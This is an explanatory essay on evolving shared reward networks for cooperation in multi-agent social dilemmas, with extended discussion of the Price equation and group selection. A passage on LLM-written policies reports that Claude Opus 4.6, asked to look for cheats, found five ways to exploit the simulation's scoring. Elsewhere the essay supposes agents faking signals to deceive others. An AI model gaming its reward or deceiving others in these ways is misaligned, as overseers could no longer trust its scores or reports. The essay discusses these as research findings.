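Wang and colleagues separated two timescales. On the fast one, an agent's policy learns by trial and error while its reward function stays fixed. On the slow one, the reward functions themselves compete, so that successful ones are copied with small random changes. The reward function is a network with a single hidden layer of two units:

uᵢ = v₁ · max(0, w₁·fᵢ + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·fᵢ + b₂)

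Here fᵢ is a list of five numbers, one for each agent in the group, with agent i's own number first. Each hidden unit multiplies these numbers by its own five weights (w₁ or w₂), adds a constant (b₁ or b₂) and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The weights v₁ and v₂ determine how much each unit's output adds to or subtracts from the intrinsic reward. The reward function has only 14 parameters, which makes it far easier to inspect than a policy.

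The 14 numbers can express several of the social rewards described earlier. If one unit has a weight of −1 for the agent itself and 0.25 for each of the other four, it measures how far the agent is behind the others' average. With a negative v, this is envy, and reversing the signs of the input weights turns it into guilt. A unit that ignores the agent's own number and has a positive v makes the agent benevolent. If both v₁ and v₂ are zero, the agent is selfish. The network cannot reproduce the original inequity-aversion formula exactly, because that formula compares the agent with each of the others separately.

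The researchers tried two kinds of input. The *retrospective* version uses each agent's trace, the same fading total of recent rewards that inequity-averse agents compare. Here the trace keeps 97.5% of its value at each step.

The *prospective* version uses each agent's own estimate of its future extrinsic reward, which these agents already compute as part of their training.

### How training works

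The main method uses two separate populations, one of 50 policies and one of reward networks. Training repeats the following steps, with 500 episodes running in parallel:

1. The program draws five policies at random, along with one reward network that all five players share.
2. The players complete an episode of 1,000 steps. At every step, the program updates the five inputs and runs them through the network once for each player, which gives each its own intrinsic reward.
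3. Each policy learns from the sum of its own extrinsic reward and its intrinsic reward.
4. The program updates the fitness scores. A policy's fitness depends on the apples its own agent ate, minus fines. The reward network's fitness depends on the total for all five players.
5. Fitter policies and reward networks replace weaker ones within their own populations, and the copies mutate.

Fitness is a moving average in which the latest episode has a weight of 0.001, so a lucky game hardly changes it. A policy or network must go through 4 million steps, or 4,000 full episodes, before it can evolve. Mutations occur at a rate of 0.1 and change a number in the reward network by 0.1 up or down, and a policy's learning settings by 20%. Unlike biological offspring, a policy's copy inherits everything the original has learned.

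A mutation of only 0.1 can have a large effect because the trace of a single apple adds up to 40 over time. If a hidden unit is active and its v is 1, raising the weight for one other agent by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 points of reward, before discounting, for each apple that other agent eats. An apple that the rewarded agent eats brings it an extrinsic reward of 1. A single mutation can therefore turn a selfish agent into one that gets more reward from a neighbour's apples than from its own, so strong social preferences can evolve without many small steps.

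Selection on the policies works against cooperation. An agent that stays in the orchard eats more than the cleaners in its group, so its policy is more likely to spread. But the copied policy keeps learning from whatever reward network it is given, so a former free rider can learn to clean if that network rewards the success of others.

Keeping the populations apart also prevents a reward network from depending on one particular policy, because each network is paired with new policies in every episode.

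### Random partners, matched partners and shared networks

Wang and colleagues compared this method with simpler arrangements. In some, each agent had its own reward network, which evolved together with its policy according to that agent's individual return. In others, agents had no reward network and learned only from apples and fines.

They also varied how the program formed groups. Under random matching, it drew five agents from the population regardless of how they behaved. Under *assortative matchmaking*, it ranked the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank together. In Cleanup, the measure of cooperation was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return had been below the group's average. The Harvest measure is crude, because an agent's return may be low because it showed restraint,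 because others fined it, or because it was bad at finding apples.

The table summarises the results for backward-looking inputs.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | no improvement | no improvement |
| One per agent | Random | no improvement | moderately better |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | very high | very high |
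| One shared by all five | Random | very high | very high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. Groups with a shared network performed about as well as matched groups with individual networks, and about as well as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. The comparison with the inequity-averse agents uses their published score rather than a new run with the same learning algorithm.

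Individual networks fail under random matching because the benefits of cleaning go to other agents. If a mutation makes one agent value others' apples and that agent starts to clean, the other four eat the extra apples. Their networks gain fitness while the cleaner's loses it, and copying the fitter networks then removes the mutation.

Assortative matchmaking solves this problem by grouping the cleaner with other cleaners, so that it eats some of the apples their cleaning makes possible. Biologists call this a green-beard mechanism, after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. The mechanism needs an honest signal, which the program supplied by counting what each agent actually did.

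Matching had no effect without reward networks, probably because there was too little cooperation to match. Agents rewarded only for apples have no lasting reason to clean, even when their partners do. Matching can spread a prosocial motive only after something else has produced it.

A shared network removes the need for a signal. Everyone who benefits from a cleaner's work has the same network as the cleaner, so the benefit cannot go to a rival network. When five agents share one network, their average individual return is the group's total divided by five, so selection would favour the same networks under either score. The researchers did not test group scoring separately, which would have required giving agents different networks and scoring each network on the group's total.

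Groups could earn similar returns in different ways. In Harvest, groups with the shared, backward-looking network divided the apples very equally and ate them later in the episode than groups without a network. Fines were more common when agents had individual networks or forward-looking inputs, which helps explain those groups' lower returns. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable even when the return was high. Selection on total return does not favor equal division, so a group with permanent cleaners and permanent eaters can be as fit as one whose members take turns.

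The published error bands show how much the agents in a population differed, not how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the whole process. They therefore don't show how reliably evolution produces a cooperative network.

### Why looking forward worked less well

In principle, forward-looking inputs should suit Cleanup, because they would not make an agent that cleans now and eats later look poor.

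With a shared network, the forward-looking version beat agents without any network but generally earned less than the backward-looking version and was less stable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the estimates. Early in training, agents can't predict their own future reward, so the network computes the intrinsic reward from five poor estimates. Agents need experience of the game to make good estimates, but the policies that would provide that experience depend on the intrinsic reward. The backward-looking version avoids this problem because it uses apples already eaten, which are known from the first episode.

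The researchers mention one exception, without showing the data. The forward-looking version performed very well when they let one agent's learning adjust another agent's estimates, which they normally prevented. But training then acts as a central system adjusting several agents together, so it no longer shows how separate learners might come to cooperate.

### What the evolved weights reward

Wang and colleagues examined the shared, backward-looking networks after 150 million training steps. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights had evolved to near zero, so only one hidden unit affected the output. The input weights were positive. They conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding.

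This is altruism in the motivational sense, and it differs from inequity aversion. A single unit with only positive input weights adds up what everyone has eaten. It cannot compare agents, which requires subtraction, so the reward would include no penalty for being ahead (guilt) or behind (envy). Inequity aversion and the evolved network thus produced similar returns in Cleanup for different reasons.

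In Harvest, the two output weights were both large but had opposite signs, so the network added one unit's output and subtracted the other's. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep other agents from taking too many apples.

Two opposing units could do this by making the reward rise and then fall. With invented numbers, let F be the sum of the five fading totals and let the intrinsic reward be

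u = max(0, F + 1) − 2 · max(0, F − 3)

The reward is 1 when nobody has eaten recently and 4 when F is 3. Above that, the second unit becomes active and the reward falls, to 1 at F = 6 and −1 at F = 8. An agent with this reward would prefer the group to eat at a moderate rate. Units with opposite signs could also compare the agent with the others if their input weights differed, so the signs alone don't show which kind of preference evolved.

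The input weights were otherwise arbitrary. Co-players were drawn at random, so the second place on the list could belong to a different agent in each episode, and there was no selection pressure to favour one place over another.

The difference between the games supports Wang and colleagues' argument for evolving rewards, since a designer might not guess which preference suits which game. Their experiments produced one reward that suits cleaning and another that suits restraint, rather than a general concern for others.

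### What the researchers did not test

Wang and colleagues did not test a network evolved in one game in the other. The Cleanup network may not do well in Harvest, because rewarding agents for everyone's recent apples also rewards the group for stripping the orchard quickly. Agents might still learn restraint if they looked far enough ahead, but the network's reward would not signal the depletion early.

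The experiments also did not mix agents that had evolved networks with selfish agents. All members of a group with a shared network had the same motives, so they never met a player with different ones during an episode. The Cleanup network appears especially vulnerable to exploitation because it rewards its agent for a free rider's apples just as it does for anyone else's, and gives the agent no reason to withhold help. Selection never penalized this weakness because these groups never included an exploiter with a different network.

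The reward networks received exact information about every agent's rewards. Wang and colleagues propose replacing this with a noisier signal that agents could observe nearby, like a smile or a frown, and studying deception. If agents could fake the signal, a fake smile would give the others as much intrinsic reward as a real apple. An agent might then learn to please its neighbours without helping them, or to seek out those who smile most.

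### Kinship and learned incentives

Wang and colleagues also suggested studying kin selection, in which a trait spreads because its carriers help relatives who are likely to carry it too. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, took up this idea with a reward that counts others' payoffs in proportion to genetic similarity:

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σⱼ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) · rⱼ

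where gᵢ is agent i's list of artificial genes and h is the share of positions at which two lists match. An agent that shares three of four genes with its partner counts the partner's payoff at three quarters of its own.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, this reward favours cooperation if

c < h · b

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative can evolve if the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost. The researchers tested it with 64 agents, one for each combination of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise individual opponents but not see their genes. They all defected without the new reward, but with it they learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above a threshold close to the one the formula predicts.

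In a second experiment, agents had to treat every opponent alike. Cooperation increased when most of an agent's connections were to others with the same genes. But the genes did not evolve in either experiment, and the researchers wrote the formula for how much agents valued their relatives. The experiments showed that learners follow such a reward but did not test whether selection would produce it.

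*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes simulated creatures that inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it during their lives, and reproduce or die of hunger or old age. No central program ranks them, so the experimenter does not decide whose success counts. The rewards concern food and movement rather than other creatures, but the same method could test whether social rewards evolve when nobody arranges the groups.

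Other researchers replaced evolution with more direct forms of optimisation. *IQ-Flow* (2023) leaves the agents selfish and learns extra incentives for them, using gradients to adjust these until cooperating also earns each agent the most reward. DeepMind's overview *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes agents that learn how to share their rewards. They learn this by reducing an upper limit on the "price of anarchy", a measure of how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interest. In several social dilemmas, this improved outcomes for every agent and for the group.

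### Language models as the source of variation

Random mutation finds good variants slowly, and since 2025 several teams have used language models to propose them instead. *LERO* (2025) has a language model write reward functions as code and improves them over generations. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) also uses a language model to design rewards for cooperative learning. LERO's tasks are team tasks, however, so its rewards do not have to overcome a motive to free-ride.

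In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had a language model write the policy directly instead of designing a reward function. The model wrote a program to control all ten agents in Cleanup, then revised it three times using feedback on their performance. In this version of Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam costs a point. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the agents' average reward, the group earned 1.79 points per step. When it was also given measures such as equality and sustainability, the group earned 2.75, although the instruction was still to maximise reward.

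Gallego explains that the same low average can come from too little cleaning or too much. Low sustainability indicates too little and low equality indicates too much, so the model can use these extra measures to decide which way to correct its program. Selection on group return has a similar ambiguity. A low return shows that a reward network did badly but not why, so evolution can only try other variants.

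In a second study, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, added an outer loop. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, edited the instructions, feedback and helper functions that another language model used to write the policies. The system kept an edit if it improved the group's score in test games and otherwise undid it. Over 12 runs, it kept 47 edits and discarded 46. Some runs aimed for the highest total return, others for the highest return of the poorest agent. These are the average results in Cleanup:

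| Model writing the policies | Outer loop's goal | Points per step, whole group | Equality | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (starting point) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best result for the poorest | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (starting point) | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highest total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
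| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best result for the poorest | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the outer loop optimized the group's total return, it settled on permanent cleaners, who ended up with large losses, and none of the four runs added a way to share the cleaning. When it optimized the poorest agent's return, all four runs added one. Three made agents take turns cleaning, and in the fourth all agents switched together between cleaning and eating. With Gemini, sharing the work reduced the group's return by only about 1%.

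Wang and colleagues selected reward networks by the group's total return, and equality in Cleanup was unstable. Gallego's results suggest that selecting networks by the poorest agent's return might make cleaning fairer with little loss of total return, but the two systems are so different that the results are only a reason to try it.

The main difference is that Gallego's agents have no interests of their own. One program controls all ten, so a cleaner cannot learn that it would do better in the orchard. As Gallego acknowledges, this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. The experiments are about finding cooperative behaviour and do not test whether self-interested learners would keep to it.

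Strong search also increases the risk that a system will exploit its scoring. In the earlier study, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat in the simulation, and it found five, including moving an agent directly onto apples. The cheats raised one agent's reward by up to 59 times and could also improve the social measures. When the models were not asked to cheat, Gallego found no such cheating in that study or in the final programs of the second.

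### Evolved rules and their opponents

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written rules for language model agents. Six agents in two teams gathered materials for building projects, and every ten turns the simulation eliminated the one that had contributed least. All six followed the same list of rules, which makes this close to a shared reward network in its structure. A language model revised the rules for 30 rounds to raise a score for the whole society:

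S = 0.5 · productivity + 0.3 · survival rate − 0.2 · conflict

The evolved rules scored 0.556. Rules to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt, knowing the objective, scored 0.332. The survival rate was the same under all three, and the improvement came mostly from productivity, which rose from 30% under the helpful-harmless-honest rules to 91% under the evolved ones. The most useful rule was to deliver materials as soon as agents had them. Agents also almost stopped talking, with social actions falling from 62.2% of all actions to 0.9%.

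Kumar and colleagues' score penalized conflict, although they say that the search had no explicit guidance towards cooperation. Wang and colleagues' score counted only apples and fines. Kumar and colleagues' agents also followed the rules as instructions and did not learn from rewards, so the gain came more from better instructions than from a change in the agents' goals.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) uses public goods and trading games to compare rules evolved this way with rules that the agents propose and vote on themselves.

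*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested a mixed group, which Wang and colleagues had not done. Three agents started with cooperative rules and three with free-riding rules, and the two sets of rules evolved in turn against each other. Players could contribute to a shared pot, which the game multiplied and divided equally, and could pay to punish one another. After 30 generations, the cooperators' score had risen from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free riders' from 0.177 to 0.782.

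The scoring largely explains why cooperation appeared to survive contact with free riders. Each side's score rewarded use of the shared pot and penalized free-riding within the side, but did not count the money that players kept. Everyone survives in this game, so the highest possible score was 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Both sides came close to it, which suggests that the former free riders had learned to contribute. When the researchers instead selected the second side only for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged 0.198, well below where they had started.

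The same problem appeared in a grid world like the first study's. Kumar and colleagues kept one side on the cooperative rules from that study and evolved only the attackers, selecting them on their own score. The attackers became builders, and the two sides' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09). The researchers then selected attackers on their lead over the other side. The attackers never took the lead in 30 generations against the same cooperative rules, but they finished well ahead in another variant that gave them an information advantage.

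Noise in the scores also mattered. Attackers selected only to harm the other side lost their advantage when each set of rules was tested in two games, but kept it for all 30 generations when each set was tested in five. Wang and colleagues averaged scores over thousands of episodes, so this noise should have affected their reward networks much less.

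## Whether the evolved result is group selection

Wang and colleagues describe their shared reward networks, where all five players have the same evolved reward function, as loosely inspired by the theory of group selection. Group selection is often weak in nature because a group's selfish members have more offspring than its altruists. An equation by the population geneticist George Price separates this disadvantage from the advantage of belonging to an altruistic group, which helps show what the shared networks changed.

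### The Price equation for groups

Take a population that consists of equally large groups. Let pᵢ be the share of altruists in group i, wᵢ the average number of offspring per member of that group (its fitness), and w̄ the average fitness of the whole population. The change in the overall share of altruists from one generation to the next, Δp̄, then satisfies

w̄ · Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢ · Δpᵢ)

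The covariance Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) is the between-group term, which is positive if groups with more altruists have more offspring. The within-group term, E(wᵢ · Δpᵢ), is the average change in the share of altruists inside each group, with more weight given to groups with more offspring. It is negative if selfish members outbreed the altruists in their group. Altruism spreads if the success of altruistic groups outweighs the losses of altruists within groups. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the same equation with fitness measured relative to the population average, so that w̄ equals 1.

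Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation by adding and subtracting one quantity. For groups, this quantity is the share of altruists that would result if the groups grew at their different rates but each kept its old composition. The between-group term is the change from the old share to this hypothetical share, and the within-group term is the change from the hypothetical share to the actual new share.

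This derivation does not depend on how altruism works, so the equation holds for any population. Critics have called it a tautology and compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should score one more goal than its opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, and had used the word "tautology" himself, but argues that rewriting a quantity can reveal relations that were hard to see. He also accepts that the equation cannot predict many generations ahead without a model of what determines fitness.

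### Two groups of five

Suppose one group has four altruists and one selfish member, and another has one altruist and four selfish members. Everyone has a base fitness of 10. Each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 3 units, which its group shares equally, so every member, including the altruist, gets 0.6.

| | Mostly altruists | Mostly selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altruists before | 80% | 20% |
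| Fitness of each altruist | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Fitness of each selfish member | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Offspring of altruists | 45.6 | 9.6 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 58 | 52 |
| Share of altruists after | 78.6% | 18.5% |

The share of altruists falls within each group. But their overall share rises from 50% to 50.18% (55.2 of the 110 offspring) because the mostly altruistic group has more offspring.

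The groups' average fitnesses are 11.6 and 10.4, so the between-group term is 0.18. The within-group term is −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.02, and dividing by the average fitness of 11 gives the rise of 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points.

Writers on group selection have likened this pattern to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, considers this a poor analogy because in the usual examples a third factor creates a misleading correlation, whereas here altruism causes the group's success.

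The rise would not last if the two groups stayed apart. The ratio of altruists to selfish members falls by at least 8% per generation in each group, so altruists would eventually disappear. Altruism can keep spreading only if some process keeps producing groups that differ as much as these.

### How much assortment altruism needs

Each altruist adds 3 to its group's total fitness but loses 1 itself, so a group with a share p of altruists has an average fitness of 10 + 2p. The between-group term is therefore 2 · Vₐ, where Vₐ is the variance of p among the groups. Within a group, an altruist always has one fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour, so the within-group term is −1 · V_w, where V_w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance inside the groups.

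Assortment, R, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

R = Vₐ / (Vₐ + V_w)

This is the definition that Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, uses. Dividing both terms by the total variance shows that altruism spreads if

(3 − 1) · R − 1 · (1 − R) > 0

which simplifies to 3R > 1. For any benefit b and cost c, the condition is bR > c. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* uses the same split to turn a kin selection model into a group selection model. The result has the form of Hamilton's rule, with assortment as the measure of relatedness.

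In the example, Vₐ is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so assortment is 0.36 and 3R is 1.08, just enough. Other ways of dividing the same five altruists and five selfish individuals give different results:

| Altruists in the two groups | Assortment | 3 × assortment | Share of altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 48.0% |
| 4 and 1 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 50.2% |
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 54.5% |

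If groups of five form at random from a large population, assortment averages 1/5 rather than zero. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* explains that this is because the measure compares an individual with its whole group, including itself. An altruist in a random group gives up 1 to produce 3 and gets back 0.6, so its net loss is 0.4.

Other researchers measure only the individual's similarity to the other four members of its group, r, which is zero in random groups. The altruist's net loss of 0.4 must then be less than r times the 2.4 that the others receive, so r must exceed 1/6. This is equivalent to the requirement that R > 1/3.

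### Applying the condition to the evolution experiment

Wang and colleagues did not measure assortment or the costs and benefits of a reward network, so this example is an illustration, not a result of their paper. An altruist here is an agent whose reward network leads it to clean, with the same invented cost of 1 and benefit of 3.

With individual networks and random groups, assortment is about 1/5, so 3R is 0.6, which is less than the cost of 1. Altruism declines from 50% to an average of 49.1% in one generation. This fits the lack of improvement in Cleanup. Harvest improved moderately under the same arrangement, perhaps because an agent that spares apples can eat some of the regrowth. If each altruist in the example produced 6 instead of 3, it would get back 1.2 for a cost of 1, and its trait would spread even in random groups. But the act would no longer be altruistic in the behavioural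 sense, because the actor would gain from it.

Matching cooperators with one another raises assortment, and altruism spreads once assortment exceeds 1/3. That threshold applies to assortment by reward network, but the program matched agents by behaviour, so how much matching helps depends on how well behaviour reflects the network. For example, an agent with a selfish network that happened to clean a lot in one episode would join a group of cooperators in the next and could benefit from their cooperation.

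All five players share a reward network, so assortment is 1. The reward function doesn't vary within the group, so the within-group term is zero. A selfish network never shares a group with altruistic ones, so it can compete with them only by giving its own group a higher return. Any network whose benefit to the group exceeds its cost will then spread.

A model by Frank shows how much this matters. Each individual has a level of competitiveness z between 0 and 1, and the average in its group is z_g. Its fitness is

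(z / z_g) · (1 − z_g)

More competitive individuals take a larger share of their group's output, but competition reduces that output. Under selection, competitiveness z settles at 1 − R, where R is assortment. When assortment is 1/5, competitiveness is 0.8 and groups produce a fifth of what they could. When assortment is 1, competition disappears and groups produce as much as possible.

Gardner reaches a related conclusion without assuming a particular kind of competition. Groups will look designed for group success only if there is more or less no selection within them, for example because all members are clones. The shared network makes the five agents clones with respect to their reward functions, so the designer has removed the conflict that weakens group selection in nature.

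The experiment also avoided two other obstacles that Frank describes. In nature, limited space or food may give all groups similar numbers of offspring, however cooperative they are, whereas the program counted a group's full return towards its network's fitness. Natural groups may also go through many rounds of internal selection before they compete with one another, but the shared networks went through none.

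The conflict remained among the policies, where selection still favoured free riders. Cooperation depended on the agents learning from their current reward network faster than selection on policies could undo it.

### A norm that nobody can refuse

Wang and colleagues say that their method is not the standard case of multi-level selection, because the policies constantly switch reward networks. In the standard case, individuals belong to a group and share its fate. In their method, five policies play one episode under a common network and then separate, and the group has no descendants.

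Biologists distinguish selection in which groups affect the spread of individual traits from selection in which groups themselves multiply or die out. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews both. The experiment is closer to the first kind, since the program copies reward networks and the group only determines their scores. One could equally call it kin selection among identical relatives, because a network that makes one agent help another is helping a copy of itself.

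Wang and colleagues mention several natural parallels. Some free-living microorganisms join together to solve a problem, as slime moulds do when they build a stalk to spread their spores. Bacteria can take up plasmids, small pieces of DNA, from their surroundings or from one another, and this can lead them to cooperate. The researchers also suggest that in humans a reward network could represent a cultural norm, which succeeds or fails with the groups that follow it. Norms could then spread regardless of how well particular individuals do.

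The comparison with norms fits the separate populations of policies and networks, but people can ignore a norm, follow a different one or only pretend to comply. The agents had no such choice because the program gave all five the same network before the episode began. The experiment may show how a norm spreads once everyone in a group has adopted it, but it doesn't explain why selfish individuals would adopt it or how a group would deal with those who refused.

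### The dispute over group selection

Before the 1960s, biologists often explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, for example, argued that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. But animals that don't limit their breeding leave more offspring, and their young eat the food that others have left.

In 1964 the biologist John Maynard Smith examined group selection with a model of mice living in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds each colony, and the colonies later disperse and mix. Selfish mice take over any haystack that contains them before the colony disperses, so altruism survives only in haystacks that started with no selfish mice. In terms of the Price equation, the model makes selection against altruism within mixed groups as strong as possible.

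George Williams argued two years later that selection on individuals could explain most supposed group adaptations more simply. As Martins and Nomura recount, many biologists concluded that group selection required rare conditions, such as small groups of close relatives with little migration between groups. Kin selection and reciprocity became the usual explanations of altruism.

Group selection returned from the 1970s onward in a more modest form, as one component of selection in populations made up of groups. Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, described sociobiology as in "theoretical disarray" and partly blamed a reluctance to revisit the 1960s rejection of group selection. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, responded to the revival by arguing that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it.

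Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the process. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists consider kin selection and multilevel selection mathematically equivalent. Both require altruists to meet other altruists often enough for altruism to evolve. *Price's equation made clear* concludes that the long debate was "largely over nothing".

The literature as a whole is more cautious. Martins and Nomura examined 94 studies, of which 68 discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Twelve affirmed equivalence without qualification and three rejected it. The other 53 said it depended on the case or that mathematically equivalent approaches could still offer different explanations.

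The terms of the Price equation do not identify causes. Suppose a trait gives its carrier one extra offspring and has no effect on anyone else. If carriers are distributed like the altruists in the example, the between-group term is 0.09, even though nobody helps anyone. Groups with more carriers have more offspring on average only because the carriers themselves do. Similarly, an increase in a group's return does not show that its members have become altruistic, because selection on group return could also favour a reward that made agents better at some task without making them help one another.

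### Beetles and hens

Experimenters can create strong group selection by deciding which groups may reproduce. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade did this with flour beetles, repeatedly selecting populations with few adults. The populations became smaller, partly because adults ate eggs and larvae.

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the experiment as a warning against wishful thinking. He argued that biologists had hoped group selection would make animals restrain their breeding because the biologists found that solution attractive. When Wade selected for small populations, they became small through cannibalism instead. A forum reply, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, objects that the experiment supports group selection, because the populations did become small and the means are irrelevant.

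The reply is right that selection among groups can work. But anyone who hopes to use it to produce concern for others also has to consider how the groups achieve the result they are selected for. The beetles don't show that group selection tends to produce cruelty, since Wade selected for groups with few adults, and eating the young is a direct way to keep that number low.

In the 1990s, the poultry geneticist William Muir kept related hens together and bred from the cages that did well as a whole. Breeding from the best egg layer in each cage may select hens that do well by pecking and bullying the others. Under Muir's method, deaths fell sharply and egg production rose. Keeping relatives together also meant high assortment, so hens that harmed their cage mates mostly harmed birds with similar genes.

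The criterion suited the hens because dead or injured birds lay few eggs, so a cage could do well only if its members fared reasonably well. But the result is better evidence of reduced aggression than of care, because a hen that ignores her neighbours raises the cage's egg count as much as one that is concerned for them.

### Robots that share food

With robots, researchers can set the costs, benefits and relatedness exactly. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an early experiment in which groups of ten small robots pushed tokens towards a wall. A small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots and gave one point to every member of the group, including those that had not helped. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push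 the small tokens, while related ones cooperated on the large tokens at the expense of their own scores.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, then tested the rule in simulation. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots, which searched for food items and pushed them to a wall. A network with 33 connection weights controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the credit for a delivered item or shared it. A robot received c if it kept the credit, while sharing gave a total of b to the other seven robots in its group and nothing to the robot that delivered the item.

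The researchers varied relatedness by placing clones in the same group. For example, a group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third had a relatedness of about 0.25. Their measure doesn't count a robot's relatedness to itself, so it is zero in random groups. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination.

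The results followed Hamilton's rule throughout. Robots shared most of their food when relatedness was greater than c/b and very little when it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing gave no advantage or disadvantage. Robots then shared about half the items on average, as they had at the start, but populations varied more than ten times as much as under the other conditions. The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, while standard derivations assume small effects.

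The robot experiments by Waibel and colleagues are strong evidence about when helping spreads, but not about motives. The robots did not learn during their lives and had no reward function. Their sensors detected food, other robots and the colour of the walls, but not whether another robot had gained anything. Their "altruism" was a single output that redirected credit. Waibel and colleagues stress that kin selection requires neither genes devoted to altruism nor sophisticated thinking. Sharing was also much easier to discover than cleaning a river, because the researchers had built it in as an option.

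Selection can also remove help that would otherwise occur by accident. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots with no memory of the past were evolved in pairs. Robots paired with clones came to help often. Those paired with strangers helped less than they did when they could not see their partner and could help only by chance. They had evolved to avoid helping, as expected when unrelated individuals meet at random and selection depends only on individual success.

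### Concern for relatives by formula

Rosseau and colleagues gave their agents a hand-written reward for relatives' success. They plan to add selection in a simulated world where agents gather food and water, fight and reproduce. A parent would give a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring, whose genes could mutate. In one proposed version, an agent would get a reward at every step for each living agent, weighted by how genetically similar the two are.

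This world would have real selection, but the basic design would not test whether concern for relatives evolves. The designer's reward formula makes every agent value its relatives, and genes affect behaviour only through the similarity scores in that formula. Selection can change which families survive, but no mutation can make an agent value its relatives less, so selection has no selfish alternative to act on. A real test would also let the strength of that concern mutate.

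Concern that depends on similarity can also lead to harm. Rosseau and colleagues imagine three types, A, B and C, where A shares 60% of its genes with each of the others but B and C share only 20% with each other. If food is scarce, B and C may fight. Under a reward that counts each surviving type once, A gets 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 per step if all survive, 1.6 if only one of the others survives and 1 if B and C destroy each other. A might therefore learn to mediate between them. But the researchers point out that A might instead help one side exterminate the other, to avoid losing both.

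### What the reward networks could have rewarded instead

Wang and colleagues' evolved Cleanup networks are better evidence of concern for others than the beetles, hens or robots, because the networks made other agents' apples rewarding in themselves. Selection depended only on apples and fines, not directly on this motive. Group selection explains why a network that got the river cleaned could spread, but not why it did so by valuing others' apples.

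The inputs explain much of the result. The backward-looking network received only the agents' recent earnings, so it could not directly reward an agent for cleaning, unlike the reputation reward of McKee and colleagues.

If the network had also received the amount of waste each agent had cleaned, a simple taste for cleaning might have evolved instead. This taste would reward cleaning immediately, rather than after apples had grown and somebody had eaten them. It might therefore have raised the group's return faster, in which case selection on that return would not have favoured concern for others over it. This is a small version of Soares's argument that kindness is only one of several ways to get its benefits. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of input would show which motive evolves when the network can express either.
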